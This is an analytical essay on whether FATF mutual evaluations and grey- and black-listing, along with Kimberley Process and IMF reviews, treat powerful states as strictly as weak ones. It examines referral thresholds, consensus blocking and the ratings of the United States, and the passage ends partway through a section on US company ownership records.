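# Whether international peer review treats powerful states as strictly as weak ones

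## How states review one another and what equal strictness means

In international peer review, states assess whether another state complies with a standard, usually by sending experts. Governments use it when they have agreed on common rules but do not want a court or a permanent inspectorate to enforce them. Experts from a few states write a report on the state under review, and the members of the reviewing body discuss it and decide what follows. The result may be only a progress report three years later, or it may be a public warning that leads foreign banks to treat the country's money with suspicion. Because the judges are governments with their own trade and alliances to protect, they may go easier on a strong state than on a weak one.

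The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, runs an elaborate peer review system. It calls its review of a country a mutual evaluation.

### One mutual evaluation, from selection to follow-up

FATF (2024) sets out each step in a rulebook. PwC's *2022 Procedures for the FATF AML/CFT/CPF Mutual Evaluations, Follow-Up and ICRG* notes that FATF amended the rulebook again in December 2025. The Plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, decides the order of review. It looks first at the age of a country's last report, ideally between five and eleven years, and then at the country's money-laundering risk and the relative size of its economy and financial sector. The current round should take six years, according to FATF (2022). A member may volunteer for an earlier slot, but the Plenary must approve any change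 to the schedule.

Five or six assessors, mostly from FATF members, then form a team that includes at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. If a country also belongs to a regional sister body, FATF and that body evaluate it together. The United States went through a joint evaluation by FATF and two regional bodies, which included a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026).

Seven months before the visit, the country sends in its new laws and an account of its risks, and other members may report how well it cooperates when they ask for help. The country has to prove both that it complies and that its system works. The team writes a note on which areas it will examine more closely and which less closely. It tries to agree on these with the country, but the team makes the final decision. It also reviews the laws that have changed since the last report and sends the country preliminary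 grades on them three months before the visit.

The visit usually takes 13 to 16 working days, and the assessors spend nine or ten of them meeting ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. They can ask to meet the firms without an official present. On the last day they hand over a written summary of their preliminary findings.

At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the Plenary, and much of the argument happens in that time. The country receives a first draft with proposed grades and has four weeks to respond. It can comment again on a second draft, which three outside reviewers also read and advise on but cannot change. It then meets the assessors in person to settle remaining disputes. All members see the text six weeks before the Plenary. A working group cuts the open questions to about five, and the Plenary debates the report for three or four hours before adopting it.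 Members can change the text only by consensus, a decision made without a vote that a few objecting members can block. This gives the assessors' draft an advantage at the Plenary, so a state that wants a better grade has reason to win the argument during drafting.

The published report gives the country two sets of grades. For technical compliance, meaning laws and rules, it is graded compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of 40 Recommendations. For effectiveness, meaning results in practice, it is graded high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes. A country that requires its banks to report suspicious transfers may get a good grade for its law but a poor one for effectiveness if the police never read the reports. Assessors use more judgement in grading effectiveness, because they have to weigh statistics and case files against the country's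 particular risks.

The grades largely settle what comes next.

| Status | What the state has to do | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Regular follow-up | Report on its own progress after about three years | Only the analysis of any changed grades for laws |
| Enhanced follow-up | Report after about three years to experts from other members, who check its progress | The experts' analysis |
| Referral | Work on priority actions, generally for 12 months, then report to a regional group of experts | No listing yet |
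| Grey list | Carry out an action plan, with deadlines, under a high-level political commitment | The state's name on a list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring |
| Black list | Complete the outstanding reforms | The state's name on a list of high-risk jurisdictions, with a call for other states to act |

Regular follow-up is the default. One non-compliant grade, or one low grade for effectiveness, is enough to put a member in enhanced follow-up, which the United States entered after its 2026 evaluation, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). Enhanced follow-up involves no public listing, but if a member still has not dealt with its priority actions, the FATF sends a high-level mission to its ministers, can issue a formal statement that the member falls short, and can raise the question of suspending it.

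Countries reach the lists by referral. A country is referred when its poor grades pass a set threshold, or when a member or regional body nominates it because it appears to pose a threat, whatever its grades. A country on the grey list has committed itself to resolve its deficiencies within agreed timeframes (FATF, 2026). FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) states that grey-listing carries no call for enhanced due diligence, the extra checks that banks make on risky customers and payments. Black-listing does carry such a call, or a harsher one. At the end of October 2026 the black list held Iran, North Korea and Burma, and the FATF asked for countermeasures against the first two and enhanced due diligence for Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Monaco had been on the grey list until the same day,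 when it left along with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so wealth alone does not keep a country off it.

The Kimberley Process uses peer review for a narrower purpose. Its participating states certify rough diamonds as free of conflict finance and review one another's controls. They agreed on peer review in 2003, revised it in 2006 and 2019, and now combine annual reports with review visits and missions, according to the World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*. In 2012, a campaigning organisation and the diamond industry took part in the monitoring group alongside governments, as Kimberley Process' *Working Groups* shows. On the first review visit to the United States, a six-person team held three days of meetings in New York and Washington, according to JCK's *First U.S. Kimberley Process Review Visit Takes Place*. Participants decide by consensus here too.

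### Where leniency can enter

A system like this could favour a strong state at four stages: which states the body reviews, what the rules require, what grade the reviewers give, and what consequences follow from the grade. A researcher who looks at only one stage may miss favouritism at the others.

The choice of whom to review mattered a good deal in the early Kimberley Process because review was voluntary. JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review* reported the expectation that any country under suspicion would apply in order to clear its name. But a country with something to hide has no such motive if it has enough standing to ignore the suspicion. The FATF closes most of this gap for its members by reviewing them all in turn. Where selection depends on nomination, however, a government may hesitate to name a major trading partner.

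Leniency in the rules is harder to spot. Suppose the members require a register of beneficial ownership (who really owns or controls an asset) for companies but not for trusts, and one leading state does most of its business through trusts. Assessors who applied the standard honestly would still give that state a good grade, because the members had left trusts out when they wrote it.

At the grading stage, the rounds of comment matter most. A finance ministry with forty specialists can contest every finding in a draft, while one with three cannot, so the stronger state may get better grades even if no assessor means to favour it. Other members can also shield a state from a grade or a penalty by objecting to it. Shielding is perhaps easiest at the last stage, because every public statement that puts a country on an FATF list needs consensus in the Plenary. Two states with identical grades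 can therefore be treated differently if one has allies in the Plenary.

### What equal strictness means

The FATF lists "transparency and equality of treatment" among the aims of its procedures but does not define the phrase. A workable definition of equal strictness is that the same shortfall, carrying the same risk, draws the same scrutiny, grade and consequence in any state. Three hypothetical pairs of states show how this definition applies.

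Arland and Besk both let people register a company without naming its real owner. They have financial sectors of the same size and attract about the same amount of criminal money, but Arland has more allies. Equal strictness means that both get the same grade and the same follow-up, and any difference counts as favour.

In another pair, Corran has the same flaw in its law as Dunmere, but a financial sector two hundred times as large. The two should get the same grade for technical compliance, but the flaw is more dangerous in Corran because far more dirty money can pass through it. The definition therefore allows closer scrutiny and firmer consequences for Corran, but not lighter ones. There is a serious argument for caution, which is that a public warning about Corran would disrupt trade and credit in dozens of countries that did nothing wrong, while a warning about Dunmere would have little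 effect outside it. But this argument concerns the harm the penalty would do, not the danger of the flaw, so a body that acts on it is being less strict with the large state, even if that is a wise choice.

Eskar and Fenn have the same flaw and the same risk, so they should again get the same grade, even though Eskar could repair the flaw in months and Fenn has only a handful of trained officials. Read literally, the definition also requires the same deadline, but the FATF deliberately departs from this. It generally gives the least developed countries two years of observation before their first report in the listing process, and other countries one. Whether or not this is defensible, it is leniency towards weak states, and a fair account of who receives favours should include it. Under a common deadline, however, Fenn would fail more often than Eskar, so a list full of poor countries could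 result from members applying rules equally to states with unequal means.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has worked on the same problem in its surveillance, the regular review of every member's economy, which IMF staff conduct rather than peers. As early as 1995, some of its Executive Directors wanted stronger surveillance of larger members, whose policies affect everyone else, according to *Evenhandedness of Surveillance*. A 2014 review found little evidence of systematic bias, though around 20 percent of country authorities felt they were not treated evenhandedly compared with advanced economies. The IMF's *Evenhandedness of Fund Surveillance* (2016) responded with the principle that members in similar circumstances should get similar, but not identical, treatment. Staff should adjust their effort for risk, both to the country and to the world economy.

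The IMF's principle and equal strictness give the same result for the first two pairs but different results for Eskar and Fenn. "Circumstances" is broad enough to cover weak administration as well as risk, so a longer deadline for Fenn could count as proper tailoring under the IMF's principle. Under equal strictness, it is a departure that needs a defence. Equal strictness is the narrower definition and suits a test of favouritism better, since almost any difference in treatment can be explained by some difference in circumstances.

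The IMF's staff saw this danger and warned that different treatment does not prove bias, but that "tailoring" should not be an automatic explanation either. In one of their invented cases, the IMF's report on Country A criticises corruption at length and the report on Country B leaves it out, although the two have similar corruption rankings. Under the staff's method, the assessors then look at four more countries with similar rankings and incomes, and ask whether each country team had comparable resources, evidence and contact with the government. If recent reports on Country B had already covered corruption prominently, the omission is acceptable. If not, the treatment was uneven. The weak point is that the assessors are a committee made up mainly of the IMF's own staff, and their findings go to the Executive Board in a report that the staff proposed not to publish. The IMF Independent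 Evaluation Office later concluded that the framework left open important questions about how it would be applied.

### Which power, and how anyone could tell

"Powerful" has at least three meanings here. The most obvious is that a state has a large economy and financial sector. A state may also control the reviewing body, either formally, through membership or office, or informally, because it supplies the expertise and sets the agenda. Third, it may have many allies in the body.

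These kinds of power often go together, but not always. A poor country with loyal neighbours can be well protected in a body that works by consensus, while a rich country outside the membership has no seat from which to object. They probably also work at different stages. Control helps most when members write the rules, and allies help most when a grade or a listing needs consensus. Economic weight makes penalties costly for other countries too, so even unfriendly members have a reason to hold back. A finding that GDP does not predict leniency would therefore leave the other two kinds of power untested.

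The central difficulty is that nobody observes true compliance. In simplified form:

observed grade = true compliance + favour + error

If a review grades countries' controls from 0 to 3 and gives Arland a 3 and Besk a 1, the grades alone don't show whether it was equally strict with both. Leaving error aside, Arland's controls may really be that much better, with neither state favoured, or both states may deserve a 1 and Arland's friends may have raised its grade. Rich states also have more trained staff and better records, so they would probably score higher even in a perfectly fair system. Equal grades prove little either, because a strong state with worse controls may have needed help to get the same grade as a weak one.

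The most direct evidence would be a grade that rose between the assessors' first draft and the adopted report, along with the arguments that led to the change. Outsiders rarely have this because FATF drafts and deliberations are confidential, but they can read the rules and compare the published grades with what members did next. If two states have the same grades and carry the same risk, but only one is put on a list, better performance can explain much less of the difference.

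## What theories of power in international bodies predict

Theorists disagree about which states an international body might treat more leniently, and why. One theory is that power protects a state, because strong states accept common rules on the understanding that they can override them when it matters. Another is that allies protect a state, so a weak state with loyal allies is also safe, while a strong state without allies is not. A third predicts that reviewers look harder at important states, because a failure in a large state hurts everyone.

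### Power protects

Weak states keep joining international bodies even though they know strong states can bend the rules. Political scientist Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains this as a bargain over outside options, meaning what a state could do without the body. The United States, for example, can often get more from a trading partner by bargaining with it alone than by going through the World Trade Organization (WTO). A state with such options cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it, while a state without them can because it has nowhere else to go. So the states reach a bargain, rarely spelled out, in which weak states get more say in ordinary times than their size would earn them, and the others let a leading state take control for a while when its interests are intense.

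Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, distinguishes outside options from formal power, such as votes and vetoes, and from informal power, such as lobbying an organisation's head or shaping its agenda. A state's formal and informal power can differ greatly. The United States has 17 percent of the vote at the IMF but "runs the show", according to PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, an account of a discussion of Stone's book.

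Russia, which the FATF had put on its first blacklist in 2000, sought an outside option before it became a member. *Shades of (in)formality* (Rodriguez Toribio, 2022), which draws on documents and 21 interviews, describes how Russia tried to establish a United Nations convention on money laundering that would have competed with the FATF's standards. The FATF's leading members later brought in both Russia and China, partly to reduce the risk of a rival organisation.

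Stone's bargain holds only if overriding the rules has a downside for strong states, usually bad publicity. Without one, they would override the rules routinely and membership would lose its value for the rest. If the downside were too great, the leading state might disengage. Stone therefore expects rare, concentrated exceptions rather than general leniency towards strong states. At the IMF, the theory predicts that the United States will push for exceptions to lending rules only for important countries in urgent need. Leaders of poor borrowing countries ask the United States to intervene, and it extracts political concessions in return, so a weak state with a strong patron can also benefit from exceptions.

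A strong state's influence also depends on who makes the decision. Judges are hard to influence because they must justify their rulings with legal reasoning, while an executive with wide discretion is much easier to influence. Stone places open deliberation among states in between, because a strong state can still shape the agenda. FATF assessors are not judges, but they must defend each grade in a published report, whereas the members decide on listing in private. If Stone is right, favouritism should therefore affect the grades less than the consequences that follow from them.

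The international lawyer Gerry Simpson describes a more open kind of privilege, which he calls "legalised hegemony". *Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) traces how a legal order based on the equality of states has accommodated great powers since the early nineteenth century. *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (Simpson, 2013) defines legalised hegemony as an arrangement in which an elite of powerful states holds constitutional privileges and duties because minor powers recognise its superior status as a political fact. States within the elite treat one another as rough equals. The permanent seats on the UN Security Council are the familiar example. Applied to peer review, this suggests looking for privilege in the membership and the written rules, where it applies routinely and no state has to ask for an exception.

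Stone's theory could be used to explain any outcome. If a strong state escapes a penalty, its interests were intense, and if it doesn't, they were not. Analysts can avoid this problem by judging the stakes of each case before they know how it ended. A grey-listing that would raise a country's borrowing costs is a high-stakes decision, whereas one middling grade among 40 is not. Stone also reports a different challenge from the political scientist Mareike Kleine, who argues that EU governments depart from formal procedure to help any member in real domestic trouble, but refuse special pleading, and that power has little to do with it. That would account for some of the same exceptions, but it also implies that small states in equal trouble get exceptions as often as large ones, which researchers can check.

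### Friends protect

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, studies how governments criticise one another over human rights. In her 2023 book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, she argues that the relationship between critic and target matters as much as the abuse. A government risks a valuable relationship when it criticises an ally, but it risks little when it criticises a rival and may welcome the damage to it. States therefore go easier on their allies, even though criticism from an ally carries more weight. Terman also told UChicago News, in *When does shaming work*, that in many cases criticism "incites a backlash".

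This theory concerns what states say, but in a body like the FATF, a country's friends can also block its listing. Under FATF procedures, the status quo stands if the Plenary cannot reach consensus, so friends of a country that is not yet on a list can keep it off by objecting. The number of objectors needed is a matter of practice. In 2019, a senior Pakistani finance official said three were needed to prevent a blacklisting, according to *Pakistan to avoid FATF blacklist with support of friends* (Ansari, 2019).

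Friendly members can help a country much less with its grades than with a nomination, because changing the assessors' draft also takes consensus. Three of them can stop a nomination but cannot turn a "low" into a "moderate". The consensus rule can even work against a country already on a list. If the experts who follow its case disagree about whether it should leave, and the members cannot settle the matter, it stays, so a few rivals can keep it there.

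### How few objections it takes

Suppose that 38 other members consider listing a country, that three objections block the listing, and that each member objects with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The listing passes if nobody objects, if exactly one member does, or if exactly two do. The chance of passing is the sum of those three cases:

P(pass) = (1 − p)³⁸ + 38p(1 − p)³⁷ + 703p²(1 − p)³⁶

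The first term is the probability that all 38 members stay silent. The second is the probability that exactly one objects, who could be any of the 38. The third is the probability that exactly two object, who could be any of 703 pairs. At *p* = 0.05 the terms are about 14, 28 and 28 percent, so the listing passes 70 percent of the time. At *p* = 0.01 it passes about 99 percent of the time, and at *p* = 0.10 only 25 percent.

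That steep fall matters for large economies. If each member has a little trade to lose and is therefore slightly more likely to object, the listing can become improbable even without a pact or a close ally. By contrast, a loyal bloc of three members who are certain to object stops the listing every time, although the average chance of objecting across all 38 members is then only about 8 percent. If every member objected independently at that rate, the listing would still pass about 41 percent of the time.

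The formula multiplies the members' chances together, which is correct only if they decide independently. In practice, governments consult their allies first, and one government's objection makes it easier for others to object. The officials whom Rodriguez Toribio interviewed agreed that FATF members settle decisions before the Plenary meets. Rodriguez Toribio traces the key decisions to a small steering group in which the most powerful members have more say.

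Suppose, then, that five of the 38 always decide together, with the same *p* as everybody else. At *p* = 0.01, the chance of a block roughly doubles, from one in 150 attempts to one in 70, because a single decision now produces five objections. At *p* = 0.10, however, the listing passes 31 percent of the time instead of 25, because the five also stay silent together. A bloc makes the result depend on fewer decisions, which helps whichever side can persuade the bloc's leader.

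This is also the main weakness of the idea that friends protect a state, because other states may induce those friends to withdraw their support. In 2018 China, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states objected together to Pakistan's nomination, but after lobbying by the United States, Germany and India no member objected at the end, The Hindu reported. Malaysia, China and Turkey did promise Pakistan their support against black-listing the following year, according to Ansari. This supports a weaker version of the theory, in which friends protect a state from the worst penalty but may give way over a lesser one.

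### Importance attracts scrutiny

A flaw does more damage in a large financial centre, so reviewers with limited time have reason to look there first. Several bodies have written this reasoning into their rules. In October 2024, FATF announced that, among countries whose results qualify them for referral, it would give priority to its own members, most high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion (FATF, 2024). It said the change was meant to target the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system.

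Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a member's share of world trade determines how often other members review its trade policies. According to *Monitoring Trade Policies/Measures*, a chapter by Japan's trade ministry, the four largest traders face a review every three years, the next 16 every five years and the rest every seven. In 2019 the four largest were Japan, the United States, China and the EU.

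More frequent review is not necessarily stricter, and governments have a reason to avoid being strict with powerful states. All members gain if a powerful state fixes its laws, but only the government that presses the complaint bears that state's anger, so each would rather leave it to another. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research institute, made a related point in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), arguing that the FATF should also apply higher standards to the financial centres that continue to facilitate illicit flows.

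A fixed timetable and a mixed team of assessors deal fairly well with the problem of who speaks up against a powerful state. The timetable means that no government has to propose the review, and the team shares responsibility for a harsh grade. These arrangements help much less with listing, where each member has to take its own position in front of the others.

### Where the predictions differ

| Stage | Power protects | Friends protect | Importance attracts scrutiny |
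|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Strong states undergo routine reviews but escape nomination | Rivals nominate a state and allies do not | Large states face earlier or more frequent review |
| Rules | Thresholds miss the flaws common in strong states | Blocs resist thresholds that would catch one of their own | Thresholds catch large states and spare small ones |
| Grade | Little favour, except where a grade would trigger a penalty | Softer comments from allies, with little power to change a draft | Deeper inquiry, which turns up more flaws |
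| Consequence | Exceptions for strong states when the stakes are high | A few loyal members block a listing | Firmer follow-up for large states |
| What would count against it | A strong state seeks an exception from a serious penalty and fails, or weak states in equal need get exceptions as often | With grades and risk equal, states with many allies land on lists as often as states with few | With grades equal, large states face lighter consequences |

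The importance column needs care at the grading stage, because if assessors spend longer on a large state and find more wrong with it, they may grade it below a small state with identical controls. Assessors can examine the large state more closely and still be equally strict, but not if they give it a lower grade for the same controls.

The three ideas can all hold at once. A body might review a large state often and grade it honestly, then hesitate to punish it. The United States is a poor case for telling the ideas apart because it is powerful, well connected and important. States with only some of these qualities are more useful. Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine was still a large power but had lost many of its friends in the FATF, while Zimbabwe in the Kimberley Process was a poor country with loyal neighbours. Russia should have fared better than Zimbabwe if power protects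 a state, and worse if friends do.

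## The written rules on who can be listed

If powerful states write rules to suit themselves, the thresholds for referral should miss the flaws most common among those states. The FATF publishes its thresholds, so outsiders can check this prediction. About 40 members adopt the rules for a network of more than 200 jurisdictions, and Tom Keatinge pointed out in RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* that only a fraction of the countries subject to the rules have any say in them.

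### How bad the grades have to be

The FATF refers a country if its grades meet any one of four tests. It tightened one of them for the fifth round of evaluations, which began in 2024, and left the other three as they were.

| Test | Fourth round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Partially compliant or non-compliant on the 40 Recommendations | 20 or more | 15 or more |
| Partially compliant or non-compliant on the core six | 3 or more | 3 or more |
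| Low or moderate effectiveness on the 11 outcomes | 9 or more, at least 2 of them low | 9 or more, at least 2 of them low |
| Low effectiveness on the 11 outcomes | 6 or more | 6 or more |

The fifth-round figures come from the October 2024 text of the FATF procedures, which FATF amended again in June 2026.

The six core recommendations are 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20. The first three require a country to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing and to impose sanctions on terrorists. The other three require banks to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Recommendations 24 and 25, on the beneficial ownership of companies and trusts, are not among the six.

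All four tests measure how widely a country fails, and none measures how dangerous a single failure is. The FATF would not refer a financial centre where the police cannot find out who owns any company or trust, if it did well on everything else. That country would be non-compliant on Recommendations 24 and 25 and get a low grade for the outcome on ownership. It would have two of the 15 failing grades needed for referral, none on the core six Recommendations, and one of the six low outcomes needed. It could get four more low outcomes without triggering the last test, provided its other six were substantial or high. By contrast, a country that is partially compliant on 15 Recommendations goes into the process even if it has no non-compliant grades.

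This probably favours rich states. A government that lacks money and trained staff tends to fall short in many areas at once. A rich one can usually pass most of the evaluation, and its remaining failures are more often ones it has chosen not to fix, perhaps because lawyers or company-formation agents oppose the change. Cutting the first threshold from 20 to 15 made the rules stricter, but mainly for countries with many gaps in their laws.

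There is a reasonable case for counting this way. The FATF intends the listing process for countries whose systems need "fundamental improvements", and a country with one large gap still has other safeguards. Its police can investigate and its banks can report suspicious payments, even if tracing the owner takes longer. The case is weaker for a major financial centre, where a single gap may let through more criminal money than a thoroughly bad system in a small economy.

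The effectiveness tests have at least made it harder to escape the grey list by passing laws alone. According to RUSI, Panama left the list in February 2016 and returned in June 2019, after an evaluation of how well its system worked in practice.

Countries with narrower problems go into enhanced follow-up, where the thresholds are much lower. Besides a single non-compliant grade or a single low one for effectiveness, any of these is enough:

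- five partially compliant grades
- one partially compliant grade on the core six
- moderate effectiveness on six outcomes

The low grade that the United States received in 2026 for ownership transparency was therefore enough by itself, as Pycraft reported.

Between evaluations, the Plenary can require a new grading if it thinks a country has weakened its law so much that it would now fail one of the core six Recommendations. For any other Recommendation, the procedures provide only for asking the country to deal with the new deficiency during follow-up. This milder rule would apply to a government that repealed its register of company owners, although the Plenary could separately demand an account of any large drop in effectiveness.

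Nomination is broader, because a delegation can nominate a country that appears to pose substantial threats, lacks important parts of the required laws, has backtracked since its evaluation, or consistently fails to cooperate with other countries. These grounds could easily cover a powerful state with one serious flaw. But another government has to make the case in writing, with supporting material, and the Plenary has to adopt the nomination by consensus. Members have seldom used this route, and the most notable case is Pakistan. A nominated country does not get the observation period that other countries have before their first report.

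### Two stricter proposals that failed

In 2019 the FATF began a strategic review of its procedures, during which members considered two proposals that would have put more FATF members into the listing process.

The first would have referred a FATF member for a single low grade on any of the 11 outcomes. If the member had not dealt with the problem within 12 months, it could have gone on the grey list. At least initially, the rule would have applied only to the 37 member countries. Its supporters wanted a way to press members that do well overall but badly neglect one area, such as the regulation of estate agents or lawyers. The rule would have referred the United States after its 2016 evaluation, and also China, Canada, Austria and Saudi Arabia.

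Britain and several regional bodies backed this proposal. Giles Thomson, who led the British delegation, had argued publicly that the FATF dealt well with countries that had problems throughout their systems but had little influence over those with major problems in one or two areas. He doubted that large countries would act promptly unless they were in the listing process.

The second proposal would have added Recommendations 24 and 25 to the core six. Failing grades on three of the resulting eight would then have led to referral. This looks like a small change, but it would have mattered a great deal to a country that failed both ownership rules. Suppose that such a country also has a 10 percent chance of failing each of the original six, independently of the others. Under the existing test it needs at least three failures among those six:

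P(referral, core six) = 20(0.1)³(0.9)³ + 15(0.1)⁴(0.9)² + 6(0.1)⁵(0.9) + (0.1)⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Under the proposed test it already has two failures and needs only one more:

P(referral, core eight) = 1 − (0.9)⁶ ≈ 47%

The real gap would be smaller because failures tend to occur together. A country with poor customer checks, for example, often has poor record-keeping too. But weak ownership rules were common, and one participant in the review put compliance in this area at about 50 percent after 20 years.

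Neither proposal won consensus. Outsiders know about the debate only from three people familiar with it, who spoke anonymously. They attributed the failure to FATF members but did not say which ones. One said that the objections to the first proposal seemed self-interested, and that some of the countries the second would have affected rejected it outright. Another, however, said that some delegations opposed the second because they thought Recommendations 24 and 25 should not be paired, and that adding them would dilute the importance of the original six.

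At least two of these three people wanted reform, so they may have been unfair to their opponents. The adopted procedures confirm the outcome they described, but can't confirm anyone's motives. There are still six core Recommendations, and a single low grade leads only to enhanced follow-up.

Opponents of the first proposal could also have given a better reason than self-interest, which is that a stricter threshold might have produced softer grades for strong states. Effectiveness grades depend heavily on the assessors' judgement. If one low grade could put a government on the grey list, governments would fight much harder over every grade, and those with the most staff and influence would probably win more often. Stone's theory supports this, because it predicts favouritism where a decision has serious consequences.

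Members accepted some tighter rules that affect powerful states. They cut the first referral threshold to 15, lowered the thresholds for enhanced follow-up, and shortened the time for dealing with priority actions from five years to three. They were more willing to accept closer reporting than a greater risk of public listing.

### The change of October 2024

The complaint that the lists fall on poor countries continued after the review. One participant said that developing countries, when asked to spend scarce money on financial controls, often asked why none of the countries making the request was on the list.

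FATF (2024) responded by giving priority for active review to referred countries that are FATF members, have high incomes and more than two banks, or hold more than $10 billion in financial assets, up from a previous cut-off of $5 billion. The FATF measures those assets by broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. Countries that meet none of these conditions go into a pool, where their regional body follows their progress. The FATF checks once a year whether they have crossed the threshold, and it can start an active review at any time if members raise concerns.

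Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed get further relief, but the FATF has described it in two ways. According to its announcement, such a country would not get priority unless the FATF agreed that it posed a significant risk. Because the FATF works by consensus, a few friendly members could then keep the country out of active review. Under the October 2024 procedures, however, a least developed country above the $10 billion line goes into the pool unless the FATF's listing committee agrees by consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk, so a few hostile members could keep it in. If it goes in, the committee can agree, on grounds of risk, to cut its observation period from two years to one.

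Elisa de Anda Madrazo, the FATF's president at the time, presented the reform as stricter for members too. She said that members meeting the criteria would "automatically enter the process", and called this "raising the bar for the membership" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *FATF President reveals new rules for deciding how countries are 'grey listed'*). But FATF members generally have financial sectors far larger than $5 billion, so the old size threshold would have exempted few, if any, of them. The 12-month observation period for members is also the normal one. Putting automatic entry in writing is useful because it leaves less room for a quiet exemption, but it applies only to members whose grades are already bad enough for referral.

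That is the main reason the reform only partly answers the complaint. It removes many weak states from the process but does not change which flaws count. If the imaginary financial centre with no usable ownership records were a rich FATF member, it would qualify for priority on all three grounds, but the FATF would not refer it.

The FATF expected the changes to cut the number of low-capacity countries it listed by as much as half. De Anda Madrazo estimated a 47 percent cut in all listings, according to O'Donoghue. If these forecasts prove right, the FATF could appear to have become stricter with rich countries when it hasn't. Suppose a list has 20 countries, 14 of them with low capacity. If seven of those 14 drop off, the six countries that don't have low capacity make up 46 percent of the list instead of 30 percent, although the FATF is no stricter with them than before. To judge whether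 it has become stricter with powerful states, researchers would have to look at how many it refers and lists rather than their share of the list.

Giving this relief to lower-risk countries is consistent with equal strictness, but broad money is a crude measure of risk. It includes deposits in a country's banks but doesn't reflect how many foreign-owned companies are registered there. Terrorism can also be financed with small sums.

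### Who has been on the lists

From 2010 to 2020 the FATF grey-listed or black-listed 65 jurisdictions. None was in the G7, and only Argentina and Turkey were in the G20. Most were in the Global South.

If the FATF had drawn 65 names at random from 200 jurisdictions, it would have picked about six of the 19 countries in the G20. The probability of picking two or fewer would have been about 2 percent, and the probability of missing the whole G7 about 6 percent. But the FATF does not list countries at random, so the comparison shows only that the absence of large economies needs an explanation. Rich countries may well have better controls, but the thresholds may also suit them, or the FATF may favour them.

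The figures also show that the poorest countries were not the main target. Of the 65, 28 ranked in the bottom half of the world by GDP, slightly fewer than the 32 or 33 expected by chance. The old $5 billion threshold probably spared many of the smallest economies. The FATF mostly listed countries in between, with financial sectors large enough for it to notice but too little capacity or influence to stay off the list.

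Some later listings suggest that wealth or good connections do not reliably protect a country. South Africa, a member of FATF and the G20, went on the grey list in 2023 and was off it by June 2026. Bulgaria was added in October 2023, according to FATF, although more than a dozen other EU members sit in the Plenary. *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (NEWS.MC, 2026) notes that Monaco was added in June 2024. In February 2026, FATF announced that it had added Kuwait, an oil-rich state, and Papua New Guinea.

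So membership, rich neighbours and high incomes don't guarantee that a state will avoid being listed. But none of these countries has nearly the economic weight of the United States or China, and listing Monaco would disturb few other economies. These cases are better evidence against the idea that friends protect a state than that the largest powers are safe.

The grey list of June 2026 had 22 names, according to FATF. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. The US Treasury's notice of the changes, as Newsroom America reported it, mentions no additions, which leaves 18:

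- **Africa:** Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam
- **Middle East:** Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen
- **Americas and Europe:** Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Haiti and Venezuela

No G20 country is on the FATF's grey list. Most of the listed countries are poor or middle-income, and Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are the clearest exceptions. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam stayed on the list with a warning about its slow reforms.

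It is too early to judge the 2024 reform by this list. The new criteria apply only to the fifth round, and a country referred because of its grades normally has at least a year before its first report, so most of the 18 countries probably entered the list under the old rules.

### What a listing costs

Governments work hard to stay off the lists because they expect foreign banks and investors to pull back if they are listed. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Earlier statistical work found that listed countries had lower cross-border bank liabilities (money owed across borders through banks). Political scientists later repeated the analysis with more complete listing records and methods suited to countries being listed at different times. They found no statistically significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or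 World Bank aid.

Their explanation is that a listing gives banks little new information. Banks already have to consult many official lists, some of which conflict, and they buy detailed data on individual clients from specialist firms. The lack of a clear average effect does not rule out serious losses in particular countries, or delays and fees that would not show up in total capital flows. But it suggests that unequal listing may hurt weak states more by damaging their reputations and pressing them to spend scarce money on reform than by reducing investment. Governments change their laws because they believe listing is expensive, even if that belief is wrong.

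Since 30 June 2026, British firms have no longer had to apply enhanced checks just because a country is on the FATF's grey list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). They must still apply them if it is on the black list. Customers from a grey-listed country may still face the same checks if a firm judges them high-risk, including because of where they are based.

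## The FATF's ratings of the United States and China

For at least twenty years the United States has had no reliable record of who owns its companies. FATF assessors criticised this gap in 2006, 2016 and 2026, so their grades show how the FATF has treated one persistent flaw in its most powerful member. China also had weak ownership rules, along with many other problems, when the FATF evaluated it in 2019. Both countries came close to referral, but in different ways.

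### The ownership gap in 2016

American companies register with a state, not with the federal government. Pasquali reported in *US States Enable Money Launderers, Undermine Federal Investigators* that the country had an estimated 13 million active legal entities, and that state governments generally did not collect accurate and timely information on their owners. The state's file on a Delaware company might name only the agent who had filed the papers. An investigator who found drug money in the company's account then had to demand records from the agent or a bank to identify the owner, which was sometimes another company.

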